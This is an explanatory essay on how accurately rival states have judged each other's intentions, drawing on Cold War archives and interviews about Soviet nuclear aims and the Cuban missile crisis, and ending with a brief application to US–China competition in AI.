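# How accurately rival states read each other's intentions, and what this means for US–China competition in AI

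## What does it mean to read a rival's intentions correctly?

A state's *intentions* are what it plans or wants to do with its power, and its *capabilities* are what it is able to do. Satellites can photograph missiles and shipyards, but intentions are harder to observe because the best evidence of them lies in the private papers and conversations of a few officials. A government deciding whether to arm, bargain or hold back must therefore judge what its rival wants, and it rarely finds out whether it was right. Since the end of the Cold War, historians have gained access to Soviet, American and Iraqi records, and in some cases they can compare what one side believed with what the other was writing in private. The comparison needs a few concepts, many of them from the American political scientist Robert Jervis, who studied how states misjudge one another.

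### Plans, aims and motives

Scholars have used the word "intentions" loosely. *Understanding the Challenge of China's Rise*, a review of English- and Chinese-language research, argues that the term needs a definition separate from motives, goals, aspirations and grand strategy. Yarhi-Milo (2013), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, defines political intentions as a state's foreign policy plans with regard to the status quo. She sorts them into three kinds. An expansionist state is determined to extend its power beyond its borders. An opportunistic state would like more power but takes it only when doing so requires little sacrifice. A status quo state wants to keep its relative position.

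Her categories leave out why a state wants what it wants, and that reason matters a good deal when choosing a policy. A *security seeker* arms mainly because it fears attack, and would cooperate if it trusted the other side. An *exploitative state* (scholars usually call it "greedy") would take advantage of a rival's restraint even if it felt perfectly safe.

A government can also misjudge a rival's next move and its long-term aims in opposite directions. In 1950 Washington underestimated the immediate danger of Chinese intervention in Korea, then overestimated China's long-term hostility. As American troops advanced through North Korea towards the Yalu River, on the Chinese border, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said there was no danger of Chinese intervention, because the Chinese understood that the United States did not threaten them. When China did intervene, American leaders still saw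 no reason for Chinese alarm and so attributed the intervention to unremitting hostility, according to *War and Misperception* (Jervis 1988). *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* (Jervis 2001) draws on evidence that Mao Zedong intervened because he believed American forces north of the 38th parallel would menace China.

Reading a rival's intentions correctly also means judging how much risk it will accept. Western leaders took North Korea's invasion of the South as proof that Stalin would run high risks to expand. Jervis writes that it now seems clear Stalin approved the invasion only because he was convinced the Americans would not resist. Western leaders correctly judged that Stalin would take territory if he could, but they overestimated the risk he would accept to get it.

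### The security dilemma

Two states that both want peace can still end up arming against each other, because the steps one takes for its own safety make the other less safe. This is called the *security dilemma*. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978) contrasts it with life inside a country, where a householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbors. Britain before the First World War needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy strong enough for that could also raid coasts and cut off colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, argued that German naval superiority would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls this half correct, because the German fleet was aimed at Britain, but the British overlooked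 how exposed German trade and colonies already were to the Royal Navy.

A laboratory game shows how fear can lead people to strike first without any wish for gain. *War or Peace?* (2017) paired 115 American, 106 Chinese and 99 Japanese students, each of whom knew only their partner's nationality. Both could press a red button within 30 seconds. In the American version, each received $14 if neither pressed. If either pressed, the first to press received $12 and the other got nothing.

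Striking a peaceful partner in this game earns $12, which is less than the $14 from holding back. But a player who cares only about the money may still do better by striking, because the partner might not be peaceful. Suppose this player expects an even chance of being quicker if both go for the button. If *p* is the probability that the other player holds back, then holding back earns 14*p* dollars on average and striking earns 12*p* + 6(1 − *p*). Holding back is better only if *p* is above three quarters, so a player who is 70% sure that the stranger is peaceful should strike anyway. If the victim of a strike kept $5 instead of nothing, the threshold would fall to about 64%. Jervis similarly argues that states can take the risk of trusting others if they can survive being cheated.

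The Chinese and Japanese students struck foreigners more often than compatriots, and they struck more often when they thought relations between the two countries were more competitive. The researchers then let those who had struck switch to a blue button, which cost both players $2 but ruined neither. From this and a further test, they concluded that the strikes were mainly defensive. Students playing for $14 are in a different position from a government, but the same arithmetic applies to states. A state may arm against a rival that it believes is probably peaceful, so its behaviour alone does not reveal what it believed.

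A correct reading of a rival's intentions can also become outdated. Leaders cannot bind their successors, as Jervis points out, and a state that is content now may become dissatisfied later.

### Two models of how rivals go wrong

Jervis's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) gives two accounts of conflict. *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a set of teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, lays out the steps of each.

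In the *spiral model*, one state threatens or punishes another, expecting it to behave better. The other state is frightened or angry and becomes more belligerent. The first concludes that its punishment was too mild and increases it. Two states with only minor differences thus work themselves into a confrontation, and the remedy is conciliation.

In the *deterrence model*, one state makes a concession, expecting it to satisfy its rival. The rival instead concludes that pressure works and demands more. When the first state finally decides to stand firm, the rival does not believe the warning, goes too far and sets off a war. The first state misjudges how its rival will respond to the concession, and the rival then fails to see that the later threat is serious. In this model, the remedy is to stand firm from the start.

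The prescriptions are opposite, and people have argued over them as if one theory must be true and the other false. Jervis thinks that this mistakes the nature of the quarrel. Someone who urges firmness and someone who urges conciliation may agree entirely about how frightened states and exploitative states behave. They disagree about which kind they are facing. That is why reading intentions matters so much, and it gives four cases:

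| | Other side sees a security seeker | Other side sees an exploitative state |
|---|---|---|
| Rival is a security seeker | Correct. Restraint is fairly safe, and both can spend less on arms. | *False alarm*. Firmness frightens the rival, which arms in turn. A small dispute can grow into a war. |
| Rival is exploitative | *Missed threat*. The rival takes concessions for weakness, asks for more and disbelieves later warnings. | Correct. Firmness may deter the rival, though it may choose to fight anyway. |

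A *false alarm* means reading a rival as more hostile than it is, and a *missed threat* means reading it as less hostile than it is. A false alarm can do more harm than wasting money on arms. If the rival was already afraid, a build-up makes it more afraid, and the harm includes whatever it does in response. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense under Ronald Reagan, left out this spiral when he argued that the United States should build up its arms if it was in doubt about Soviet intentions. He reasoned that it would need the arms if the Soviets were aggressive and would only have wasted money if they were not.

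The more famous misreading is Britain and France's failure to recognise the threat from Hitler. Jervis argues that if they had understood him, they would have fought much earlier, while the military balance favoured them. They would still have had to fight. Reading a rival accurately improves a government's choices, but some conflicts are real and remain even when a government understands them.

The table oversimplifies in at least two ways. First, some fearful states cannot be reassured. Stalin may have wanted security above all, but it is hard to see what would have made him feel secure short of American power leaving Western Europe. Jervis calls cases where the two sides cannot both be secure a "deep" security dilemma. Conciliating such a state could be as fruitless as appeasing an aggressor, even though its motives are defensive. Second, rising hostility does not necessarily mean that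 either side has misread the other. In *Three Types of Spirals*, Stephen Van Evera distinguishes spirals that rest on error from those in which a state knows that its defences threaten others but sees no other way to be safe. And in the 1930s, the threats exchanged by the United States and Japan mostly revealed that the two wanted incompatible things in China.

A government that doesn't know which row of the table describes its situation would want a policy that does limited harm in either case, firm enough to deter a hostile rival but reassuring enough not to frighten a peaceful one. That depends partly on whether it can send *costly signals*, acts that would be harder for a hostile state than for a peaceful one, instead of *cheap talk*, which either could produce.

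### How to score a reading

Observers cannot deduce what a state wanted just from what it did, because fear and ambition often produce the same act. Rosato (2014), in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, goes further, arguing that neither a state's behaviour nor its domestic character is a reliable guide. To check a past judgement, scholars therefore establish what one government believed about its rival at a given date, preferably from internal estimates rather than speeches. They then compare that belief with the rival's own records from the same period, or with what its officials said afterwards.

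The historian R. W. Seton-Watson used private papers to judge Russia's intentions in the Eastern crisis of the 1870s, when Benjamin Disraeli's government feared Russian expansion. He concluded that the tsar's telegrams to his ambassador in London would have reassured even the most confirmed Russophobe in the British cabinet, which makes the episode a false alarm. Jervis points out that if the British had been able to read the telegrams at the time, and the Russians had known it, the tsar could have used them to deceive. Private papers are good evidence largely because their writers did not expect the rival to see them.

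Estimates of a rival's capabilities are easier to check than estimates of its intentions. In *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy*, published in The Strategy Bridge, the historian Kyle Balzer recounts that American analysts in 1955 expected nearly 800 Soviet heavy bombers by 1960. Neither the feared "bomber gap" nor the "missile gap" that followed it ever appeared, and reconnaissance was enough to expose the error. Balzer blames *mirror imaging*, the assumption that a rival shares one's own reasoning and values.

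His next example concerns intentions and is much harder to score. Robert McNamara, defense secretary for most of the 1960s, hoped that American restraint would persuade Moscow to settle for a stable nuclear stalemate. The Soviet build-up continued, so he was wrong about what Moscow would build. After the Cold War a Soviet nuclear planner, General Andrian Danilevich, told interviewers that the Kremlin "strove to achieve superiority". Jervis, who also draws on post-Cold War evidence, finds that after the mid-1960s neither side sought superiority for political leverage, and that both were driven by "nightmares of inferiority". The two findings are compatible, because Danilevich's remark does not show whether Moscow acted from ambition or from fear.

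### What the archives cannot settle

Archives tend to open where regimes have fallen. The Allies captured Germany's papers in 1945, much of the Soviet record became available only as the Soviet Union collapsed, and American forces seized Iraq's files after the 2003 invasion. The United States declassifies its own files, but late and only in part. The evidence therefore comes disproportionately from governments that fell. It can also come from the wrong state to settle a dispute about intentions. As Jervis notes, nothing in Soviet files can refute a claim that the United States was the expansionist party.

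Testimony fills some gaps, but witnesses have reputations to protect. While in office, Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger defended détente, the relaxation of tension with Moscow in the 1970s, on quite different grounds from those they gave later, when they wrote that it was a way to gain time until Americans would tolerate renewed competition. A historian who had only the memoirs would misjudge the policy's purpose, or at least the purpose its makers stated at the time.

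The choice of cases is also skewed because, as Jervis concedes, scholars study conflict far more than peaceful relations. In *Deterrence and Perception*, he found it hard to name even a mild international conflict in which both sides fully understood each other's views, and in a 1988 article he judged that states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it. He may well be right, but nobody knows how often rivals read each other well and no conflict followed, so these cases cannot show how often rivals misread each other.

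Sometimes there may be no settled intention to find, because officials can act first and then form beliefs to fit. Even when a leader's aim is known, whether it looks defensive or offensive can depend on how far back one traces the reasons behind it. Nikita Khrushchev's missiles in Cuba look defensive if he wanted to protect the island and offset American nuclear strength, but offensive if, as later scholarship suggests, he meant to use the added strength to press the Western powers over Berlin. Jervis, however, finds defensive reasons for Khrushchev's concern with Berlin: keeping West Germany without nuclear weapons and propping up East Germany. Yarhi-Milo read more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to study how governments judged Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union. She declined to say whether the judgements were correct, because she would first have had to establish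 what those states' leaders actually believed their own intentions to be.

In hindsight, people who read a rival's intentions correctly get too much credit for their reasoning. Soon after Hitler took power, Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the British Foreign Office, concluded that Germany would rearm as fast as it could in order to overturn the status quo. He was right, and he credited his insight and his knowledge of the Germans. Jervis doubts that he reasoned better, or had more evidence, than the officials who disagreed with him. People whose judgements seem to have been wrong are just as often treated unfairly. An analyst who gave odds of nine to one that a rival was aggressive has not been refuted if the rival proves peaceful, because that should happen in one case in ten. Only a long run of similar judgements could show whether the odds were sound, and such a record is seldom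 available.

These problems are not equally severe. Records can often show whether a government had a particular plan at a particular date. They provide weaker evidence of motive, and the weakest evidence of what a rival would have done if it had been treated differently. Jervis thinks even complete archives might not answer that last question.

### The United States and China in AI

Washington and Beijing face the same problem over artificial intelligence, and they have no archive to consult. Their distrust is older than the technology race. Yarhi-Milo quotes a 2012 Brookings report that called mutual distrust of long-term intentions a central concern between them. A former Pentagon strategist, writing in Duck of Minerva's *How to Disrupt Feedback Loops of War in Beijing and Washington* (2023), was unsure whether either country's intentions were really defensive. Official texts do not resolve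 such doubts. The Asan Forum's *Deciphering China's Intentions* notes that the old Chinese maxim about hiding capabilities and biding time is followed by four characters meaning that China should still "do something". AI makes intentions harder to read because a government may race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, either because it fears its rival will get there first or because it wants to dominate. It needs much the same chips and data centres in both cases. A false alarm could push two governments that are mainly afraid into a race neither wanted, but if one of them is exploitative, the other's restraint could hand it a lead.

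## How well did Washington and Moscow read each other's long-term military aims?

For most of the Cold War, American officials argued about whether the Soviet Union was building nuclear weapons to prevent a war or to win one. Much of the evidence on who was right comes from interviews with Soviet officers and officials in the early 1990s. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) compiled these interviews for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which compares American military strength with that of rivals. *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, 1995), a doctoral thesis at Edinburgh, used the same interviews to score American estimates issue by issue.

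### The witnesses

John Hines had commanded American soldiers in Germany and then worked with Washington's analysts of Soviet forces for about nine years. The interview records cover 22 people from the Soviet side and seven Americans. The Soviet interviewees included Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, who headed the General Staff, which planned Soviet wars, from 1984 to 1988. General Andrian Danilevich, another interviewee, joined the General Staff in 1964, stayed for 26 years and led the writing of its three-volume strategy guide. Others had run missile institutes, served in the Strategic Rocket Forces or worked in the Communist Party department that oversaw the arms industry. The Americans included two former defense secretaries, James Schlesinger and Harold Brown, and Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. Hines also used published analyses and declassified summaries of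 National Intelligence Estimates, the joint judgements of the US intelligence agencies.

He asked everyone the same questions where he could, tried to interview people alone so that they would not echo one another, and returned to the best informed over several years. Many of them distrusted him and disliked tape recorders, so he wrote up a good number of the conversations from notes. He also tried to use the Soviet archives, but almost nothing later than 1963 was open. He could check the testimony against some documents from the period, including a classified Soviet military journal and lectures that an Afghan colonel had copied out at the General Staff's academy between 1973 and 1975.

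### Deterrence

Most American officials and analysts believed that Moscow kept nuclear weapons mainly to stop the United States from using its own. A vocal minority believed that Soviet leaders expected to fight and win a nuclear war.

The witnesses' accounts supported the majority view. Akhromeev said the Soviet Union had accepted deterrence by the late 1960s. In June 1968 Iurii Mozzhorin, who directed the country's leading missile research institute, presented calculations to a defence ministry council showing that the Soviet Union could not win a nuclear war even if it struck first. The official position was still that victory was possible. Vitalii Tsygichko, who modelled nuclear war for the General Staff, said ideology required this position, and Danilevich said later models used figures that made the destruction look more bearable.

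The minority therefore had real Soviet texts to quote, but Hines thought they were comparing unlike things. In the Soviet Union, generals wrote about how to fight a war, while the best-known American writers on nuclear strategy were political scientists and lawyers who wrote about how to prevent one.

Danilevich, who was there, described a 1972 exercise in which officers showed Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, the results of a simulated American first strike. The simulated strike had killed 80 million Soviet citizens and destroyed 85% of the country's industry. The officers then gave Brezhnev a button and asked him to order the retaliation. Danilevich recalled that Brezhnev turned pale, sweated and trembled, and asked his defence minister, Andrei Grechko, several times whether this was definitely an exercise. According to Danilevich, the political leaders took part in no other nuclear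 exercise up to 1990 and left the General Staff to work out its own scenarios.

The story comes from one man's recollection twenty years after the event. If it is accurate, Brezhnev dreaded nuclear war, which is strong evidence against the idea that he expected to win one. But a leader who dreads nuclear war can still want to take advantage of a rival in every way short of it, so the story doesn't show that the Soviet Union was a security seeker.

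Some Americans who were right about deterrence erred in the other direction by thinking that Moscow had also accepted *mutual assured destruction*, a balance in which each side leaves itself open to devastating retaliation so that neither attacks. Danilevich said that the Soviet Union never saw its own vulnerability as desirable. Soviet planners thought the balance was unstable because more accurate missiles or extra warheads could quickly put one side ahead, so they felt safe only if the Soviet Union was ahead.

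### First strike and pre-emption

A first strike starts a nuclear war. A *pre-emptive* strike is an attempt to hit an enemy who seems about to launch. The two may look the same to the victim, but the intentions behind them differ.

American officials disagreed about how likely Moscow was to pre-empt. Schlesinger thought the possibility was remote. Brown thought Soviet political leaders might refuse even if military doctrine called for it. Brzezinski and Fred Iklé, a Pentagon official under Ronald Reagan, took the danger more seriously, mainly in a European war in which NATO had used nuclear weapons or decided to.

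In the 1960s, the witnesses said, the Soviet Union planned to pre-empt an American attack because it had little alternative. Crews needed five or six hours to fuel a missile and two or three more to attach the warhead, and an American strike would have landed before they finished. Older commanders also remembered Germany's surprise attack in June 1941. In July 1969 the leadership met near Yalta and decided in principle to build forces that could respond to an attack. The Soviet Union then acquired better warning systems and missiles that could launch within minutes, and around 1980 its political leaders renounced pre-emption.

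The Soviet military never quite trusted the new policy of waiting to be hit before launching its missiles. Viktor Surikov, a senior missile engineer, said the General Staff never really accepted it. Aleksei Kalashnikov, a former head of the rocket forces' science committee, calculated that the country could launch only 2% of its missiles after a full American attack. The rocket forces' own institute put the figure at 10%. Hines concludes that Moscow would not have ruled out pre-emption in a crisis.

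Officials who had played it down therefore missed a threat, though the threat came from Soviet fear. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) warns that American leaders might have taken a step in a crisis without realising that it could provoke a nuclear attack.

### What Moscow thought Washington was planning

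Almost all the Soviet witnesses said they had believed the United States was preparing a first strike. They cited accurate American missiles with several warheads each, nuclear weapons based in Europe, and Washington's refusal to promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

The Soviet belief that American missiles were meant for a first strike came partly from an engineering inference. Between 1964 and 1966 Soviet researchers set off explosives near missile silos at a test site and concluded that a nuclear blast at ground level would probably disable any silo within about a kilometre. They assumed that American scientists had discovered the same thing. Then satellite photographs showed that American silos stood fairly close together under thin covers. The General Staff decided that nobody who planned to fire only after being attacked would build silos that way, so the missiles must be for striking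 first.

The Americans measured success differently from the Soviets. They wanted to cause damage visible by satellite, and explosions in the air were better for that. Each side seems to have assumed that the other judged success as it did, an error known as mirror imaging. The same error misled Washington when the Soviet Union cut the time it needed to launch. Most American observers thought it was preparing a pre-emptive strike and did not see how much it feared losing its missiles in their silos.

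Soviet officials also misread a deliberate American signal. Carter's directive PD-59 set out plans to strike what Soviet leaders were thought to value most, including their own hold on power. American officials let the gist leak, hoping to deter an attack on the West. Soviet officials thought it was a plan to wipe out their leadership in a surprise attack. The word "deterrence" also caused trouble, because Soviet translators used a word for intimidation when Americans were doing it and a word for restraint when the Soviet Union was.

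The Soviet fear had some basis. Burr and Savranskaya note that the American nuclear war plans of the early 1960s, which shaped later ones until the mid-1970s, included an option to strike first on unequivocal warning of a Soviet or Chinese attack. Each side had prepared to strike first if it thought the other was about to attack. This is very different from planning an unprovoked attack, and Hines believes that neither government wanted war. Akhromeev reached a similar view after meeting the American Joint Chiefs of Staff in 1988, concluding that each side had been wrong about the other's intentions for years.

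### Limited nuclear war

In the 1970s American strategists wanted options short of all-out war, such as a few strikes on military targets after which both sides might stop. Most officials thought Moscow had prepared no comparable options, but a few analysts thought it was preparing to fight a limited nuclear war in Europe. The Soviet government said publicly that it would answer any use of nuclear weapons on a massive scale.

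That threat was partly a bluff. By the late 1970s the General Staff was studying smaller nuclear responses. If the Americans fired 20 weapons, Danilevich said, Soviet forces might fire 15 or 30 in return, though an equal number seemed best. One plan called for firing six missiles at Europe and two at the United States. Officers kept these studies secret to avoid weakening the threat. General Gelii Batenin told Hines and colleagues that Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, Akhromeev's predecessor, opposed limited nuclear war in any form, because NATO would be more likely to use nuclear weapons if it thought Moscow might keep its own response limited.

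Nobody seems to have decided how the Soviet Union would respond to a limited American attack. Vitalii Kataev had worked for 18 years in the party department that dealt with the arms industry, close to the country's top leaders. Hines asked him how they would have responded to three American strikes on isolated military targets in Siberia and the Far East. Kataev first gave the official answer, but when Hines pressed him, he struggled for some time and said he just didn't know. Most Americans had judged Soviet attitudes to limited war about right, but Soviet leaders may not have formed any intention on this question.

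The dispute over nuclear war also drew attention away from a more plausible danger. From the late 1970s, the Soviet General Staff hoped to win a war in Europe without using nuclear weapons. Its forces would advance about 500 kilometres in five to seven days, while the SS-20, a new mobile missile, deterred NATO from using its own nuclear weapons. Batenin described the plan as a counter-offensive after a NATO attack, but it would still have alarmed NATO.

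Hines had argued in the early 1980s that Moscow was preparing for something like this. NATO's commander, General Bernard Rogers, listened to him for hours. Hines recalls that when he briefed the Joint Chiefs, intelligence managers who expected the Soviets to use nuclear weapons early cut his presentation to twelve minutes and told him to answer questions with "yes" or "no" if he could.

### Why Moscow built so many weapons

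Brown believed that Soviet leaders accepted *parity*, or rough equality, with the United States. Schlesinger, Brzezinski and Reagan disagreed, and they were right. Danilevich and Tsygichko both said that Moscow had sought superiority, and Tsygichko added that the political leaders set out to get ahead once they had reached parity in the early 1970s.

Hines thinks their reasons were mostly defensive. They expected to fall behind if they stopped, and they wanted to protect the Soviet position in Europe and elsewhere. This fits Jervis's view that both sides feared inferiority, but it would have done little to reassure Washington, since a rival that feels safe only when it is ahead creates a "deep" security dilemma. Protecting Soviet influence elsewhere could also easily turn into extending it, and Hines thinks the growing arsenal emboldened Soviet expansion.

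The bigger surprise was how little strategy had to do with the number of Soviet weapons. The witnesses said that the arms industry usually got its way, whereas American analysts had assumed that the military decided what it needed and factories supplied it. The analysts therefore took the large and varied arsenal as a sign of an ambitious war plan. At the Yalta meeting in 1969, for example, Soviet leaders had to choose between two new missiles, and they built both. At one point the country had up to twelve types of intercontinental missile in service. When Dmitrii Ustinov, who had spent his career running the arms industry, became defence minister in 1976, one general felt that the enemy had taken over the armed forces.

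Kataev told a story about a factory director who asked Ustinov to buy a few dozen more missiles. When Ustinov asked what he was supposed to do with them, the director asked how else he was to feed his workers, and Ustinov took the missiles. An analyst at the rocket forces' institute later wrote that by 1979 the stock of stored missiles was ten times what the forces on alert required. American analysts who noticed the surplus thought it was a reserve for reloading silos during a long nuclear war.

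Andrew Marshall, who ran the Office of Net Assessment and had sponsored the study, was not fully persuaded that industry set the size of the forces. General Staff officers also had an obvious interest in blaming their old rivals in industry. But Kataev and several other witnesses came from the industrial side and gave much the same account.

Soviet fears and industrial interests could also reinforce each other. Sergei Blagovolin, a Moscow researcher, told Hines and colleagues about a Soviet study from around 1971, which estimated that the United States could be producing 50,000 tanks and 50 nuclear submarines a year within months of mobilising. Officials used the estimate to justify Soviet arms programmes through the 1970s and 1980s.

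Hines infers that American restraint would have done little to reduce the number of Soviet missiles, although American technology strongly influenced their design. If he is right, McNamara's hope that Moscow would settle for a stalemate failed largely because of how Soviet factories were run.

### The missiles Washington did not expect

A few years after the "missile gap" proved imaginary, American analysts made the opposite mistake. The Soviet Union had 209 operational launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) between 1963 and 1965. By mid-1970 it had 1,371. Garthoff, in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a chapter published by the CIA, compares successive National Intelligence Estimates with what Moscow built:

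| Date of estimate | Forecast of Soviet ICBM launchers | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| October 1963 | 400–700 by 1969 | 858 |
| October 1964 | 400–700 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | 500–800 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| October 1966 | 800–1,200 by mid-1976 | 1,601 |

In 1964, even the Air Force, which usually gave the highest figures, forecast only 600 to 900 Soviet launchers. The Soviet Union had 1,601 in the mid-1970s, and might have had more if the 1972 arms control agreement had not frozen construction.

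American analysts could see the missiles the Soviets already had, and their figures for the current year and the next one or two were accurate. But they misjudged how many missiles Moscow would consider enough. In 1965 they assumed that Soviet leaders wanted "a satisfactory deterrent", which would require several hundred missiles. The low end of their forecasts did not reach about the size of the American force until 1967.

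American analysts had made a similar mistake about shorter-range missiles. In 1960 they estimated that the Soviets needed 250 launchers, but Moscow deployed 709. Garthoff blames mirror imaging. In his view, Americans considered Europe a secondary theatre and assumed the Soviets did too, whereas Soviet planners saw NATO's nuclear forces close to their borders. If Hines's witnesses are right about the arms industry, ICBM estimates had a further problem, because analysts were trying to work out how many missiles would satisfy Soviet strategists while manufacturers had their own reasons to keep producing them.

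### Team A and Team B

As the real numbers came in above the forecasts, Washington grew more worried about Soviet aims, and critics complained that the official estimates were too lenient. In 1976 the director of central intelligence, George H. W. Bush, let a group of outsiders, known as Team B, see the secret evidence and write a rival assessment. Its chairman was Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian, and its members were chosen because they already took, in the report's words, "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat. Team A, the intelligence agencies' own analysts, wrote that year's National Intelligence Estimate.

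Team B concluded that Moscow wanted as much superiority as it could get, saw nuclear weapons as tools of coercion, and believed that it could fight and win a nuclear war. The team accused the official analysts of mirror imaging, or assuming that Soviet leaders shared American ideas about deterrence.

The official estimate was more hedged. It said the vigour of Soviet weapons programmes might mean Moscow was seeking superiority, and that Soviet doctrine considered nuclear war winnable. The agencies behind it disagreed. Military intelligence thought Moscow believed it could develop the ability to fight a nuclear war, survive it and dominate afterwards. The State Department's intelligence bureau refused to describe the Soviet posture as war-winning, and thought Moscow mainly wanted to avoid falling behind.

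Judged by the later testimony, Team B was right that Moscow sought superiority, and said so more definitely than Team A. It was also right that Soviet officers saw no contradiction between deterring a war and preparing to fight one. Its most frightening claim, that Moscow was confident of victory, was wrong. The State Department's analysts were more accurate on that point. They also identified a motive that several witnesses confirmed, though they underestimated how far it would take Moscow. Neither team understood the role of industry.

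Hines thinks Team B and its allies were themselves guilty of mirror imaging, because they attributed to Moscow the strategy they wanted for the United States. He reports that a senior strategist who had worked on the official estimates admitted something close to this. The strategist said he had been more eager to portray the Soviets as willing to think about fighting a nuclear war partly because he was frustrated that American leaders would not. Several members of Team B, including Pipes, Paul Nitze and Paul Wolfowitz, later joined the Reagan administration.

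In the CIA's retrospective volume, Garthoff judges that the agency's record was good overall and probably the best in the intelligence community, because it had less of an institutional stake in the answer than the armed services did. For thirty years, the Air Force dissented from most of the relevant estimates, arguing that Moscow was after decisive superiority. Garthoff also criticises the CIA, which shared in the unanimous judgement that Moscow probably would not put missiles in Cuba. Analysts leaned towards the worst plausible case because they thought it prudent, and they treated Soviet aims as fixed, rarely asking whether Moscow was reacting to the United States.

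Garthoff, a former CIA analyst, had his own position to defend. He had argued in 1982 that Soviet leaders no longer sought superiority, but Hines's witnesses contradict this. He and Hines also differ over how much Moscow reacted to Washington. Hines's evidence suggests that Moscow reacted a good deal in the kinds of weapons it built, but much less in how many it built.

### The scorecard

| Question | Reading at the time | Later evidence | Result |
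|---|---|---|---|
| Did Moscow expect to win a nuclear war? | Most Americans: no. Team B: yes | Leaders doubted that the country would survive | False alarm by the minority |
| Would Moscow pre-empt? | Many US officials: unlikely | Possible in a crisis, even after 1980 | Missed threat |
| Had Moscow prepared for limited nuclear war? | Most US officials: no | The General Staff had studied it, without a political decision | Roughly correct |
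| Did Moscow seek superiority? | Brown: no. Schlesinger and Team B: yes | Yes, largely from fear of falling behind | Missed threat by the optimists |
| How many ICBMs would Moscow build by 1970? | 400–700 (1964 estimate) | 1,371 | Missed threat |
| Did the size of the arsenal reflect a war plan? | Most US analysts: yes | Industry drove much of it | False alarm about its purpose |
| Was Washington preparing a first strike? | Soviet officers: yes | US plans had a pre-emptive option | False alarm, with some basis |

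Hines found that the Americans erred more often toward alarm than toward complacency. He also found that senior officials did better than the analysts who advised them, apparently because the officials looked at the data themselves and ignored much of the commentary.

The testimony in the right-hand columns is most convincing where it was awkward for the person giving it. Soviet generals gained nothing by admitting that they had sought superiority, or that their threat of massive retaliation was less automatic than they had claimed. Their testimony is less convincing where it flatters them, as when they said they had never intended to use nuclear weapons first.

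Well-placed people contradicted one another even on matters of fact. Kataev and a former deputy chief of staff of the rocket forces said that the Soviet Union had deployed "Dead Hand", a system that would launch missiles automatically after an attack if leaders had switched it on beforehand. Surikov, who claimed to have helped design it, and Danilevich both said that work on it had stopped. Witnesses also disagreed about how close to war the General Staff had felt in the early 1980s. These insiders' accounts of what Brezhnev wanted therefore need a good deal of caution, especially since none of them had sat in the Politburo, which made the final decisions.

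Much of the evidence also depends on two men, Danilevich and Hines. Danilevich is the source for the 1972 exercise and for most of the detail on limited strikes, and Hines calls him a collaborator in the study. Hines had spent the 1980s arguing that Moscow wanted to avoid nuclear war, and his conclusions largely support his side of that debate. He also checked what people told him partly against his own experience. Burr and Savranskaya cite later meetings of Soviet and Western veterans that support several of his findings, but Tsygichko, one of his main witnesses, took part in one of those meetings too.

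Hines's least secure conclusion is that American restraint would have made little difference to the size of the Soviet arsenal. His witnesses could describe the pressure from the factories at first hand, but they could only guess how Brezhnev would have dealt with it if the United States had stopped building weapons.

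## How well did rivals read each other at moments of decision?

Hines's Soviet witnesses mostly described aims Moscow had held for decades. Governments also have to guess what a rival will do in the next few weeks, often with little evidence and no time to correct a mistake. Historians can now check such guesses against records from four episodes: the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, the 1979 Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, a 1983 NATO exercise, and the long US–Iraq confrontation that ended with the 2003 invasion.

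### Cuba, 1962

In the summer of 1962 the Soviet Union was shipping large quantities of arms to Cuba, where an American-backed invasion at the Bay of Pigs had failed to overthrow Fidel Castro the year before. On 19 September, American intelligence agencies judged in the CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962) that Moscow mainly wanted to protect Castro from another American attempt. They wrote that medium-range missiles in Cuba would give the Soviet Union a considerable military advantage, but would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date" and would mean taking far more risk than Moscow had taken before. They thought a Soviet submarine base was more likely than missiles.

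Khrushchev had decided to send the missiles months earlier. On 14 October an American U-2 spy plane photographed the launch sites.

Kent (1964), who headed the CIA board responsible for the estimate, later defended it in *A Crucial Estimate Relived*. He noted that observers in Cuba had sent in more than a thousand scraps of information over six months, but a later inquiry could connect only eight to the missiles. Kent thought two or three of these should have made the analysts stop and think, but none had arrived by 19 September. Without direct evidence, the analysts relied on how cautiously Soviet leaders had behaved in earlier crises and assumed that Moscow knew how strongly Americans felt about Cuba. Kent wrote that they missed the decision because they "could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake".

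Kent took some comfort from what happened next. Americans reacted as his analysts had expected, and Khrushchev had to withdraw the missiles. But this shows only that the analysts had worked out what a careful, well-informed Soviet leader ought to do. Their forecast depended on how Khrushchev saw the United States, and they had little evidence about that. John McCone, the CIA's director, suspected that the missiles were coming, but he was relying on intuition. *The Perils of Analysis* (Smith, 2007), which re-examined Kent's defence for the CIA's own journal, notes that Kent himself had described many of the traps that analysts fall into, and draws the lesson that knowing about them was not enough to avoid them.

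Khrushchev's information about the United States, and even about Cuba, was poor. Radchenko and Zubok, in *Blundering on the brink*, use recently released Soviet documents to show that he expected to keep the missiles he sent to Cuba secret until they were in place. The commander of his missile forces had visited Cuba and told him that palm trees would hide the missiles. Officers who then flew over the sites saw that the trees stood 40 to 50 feet apart and covered only a sixteenth of the ground. They told their superiors, but the news apparently never reached Khrushchev.

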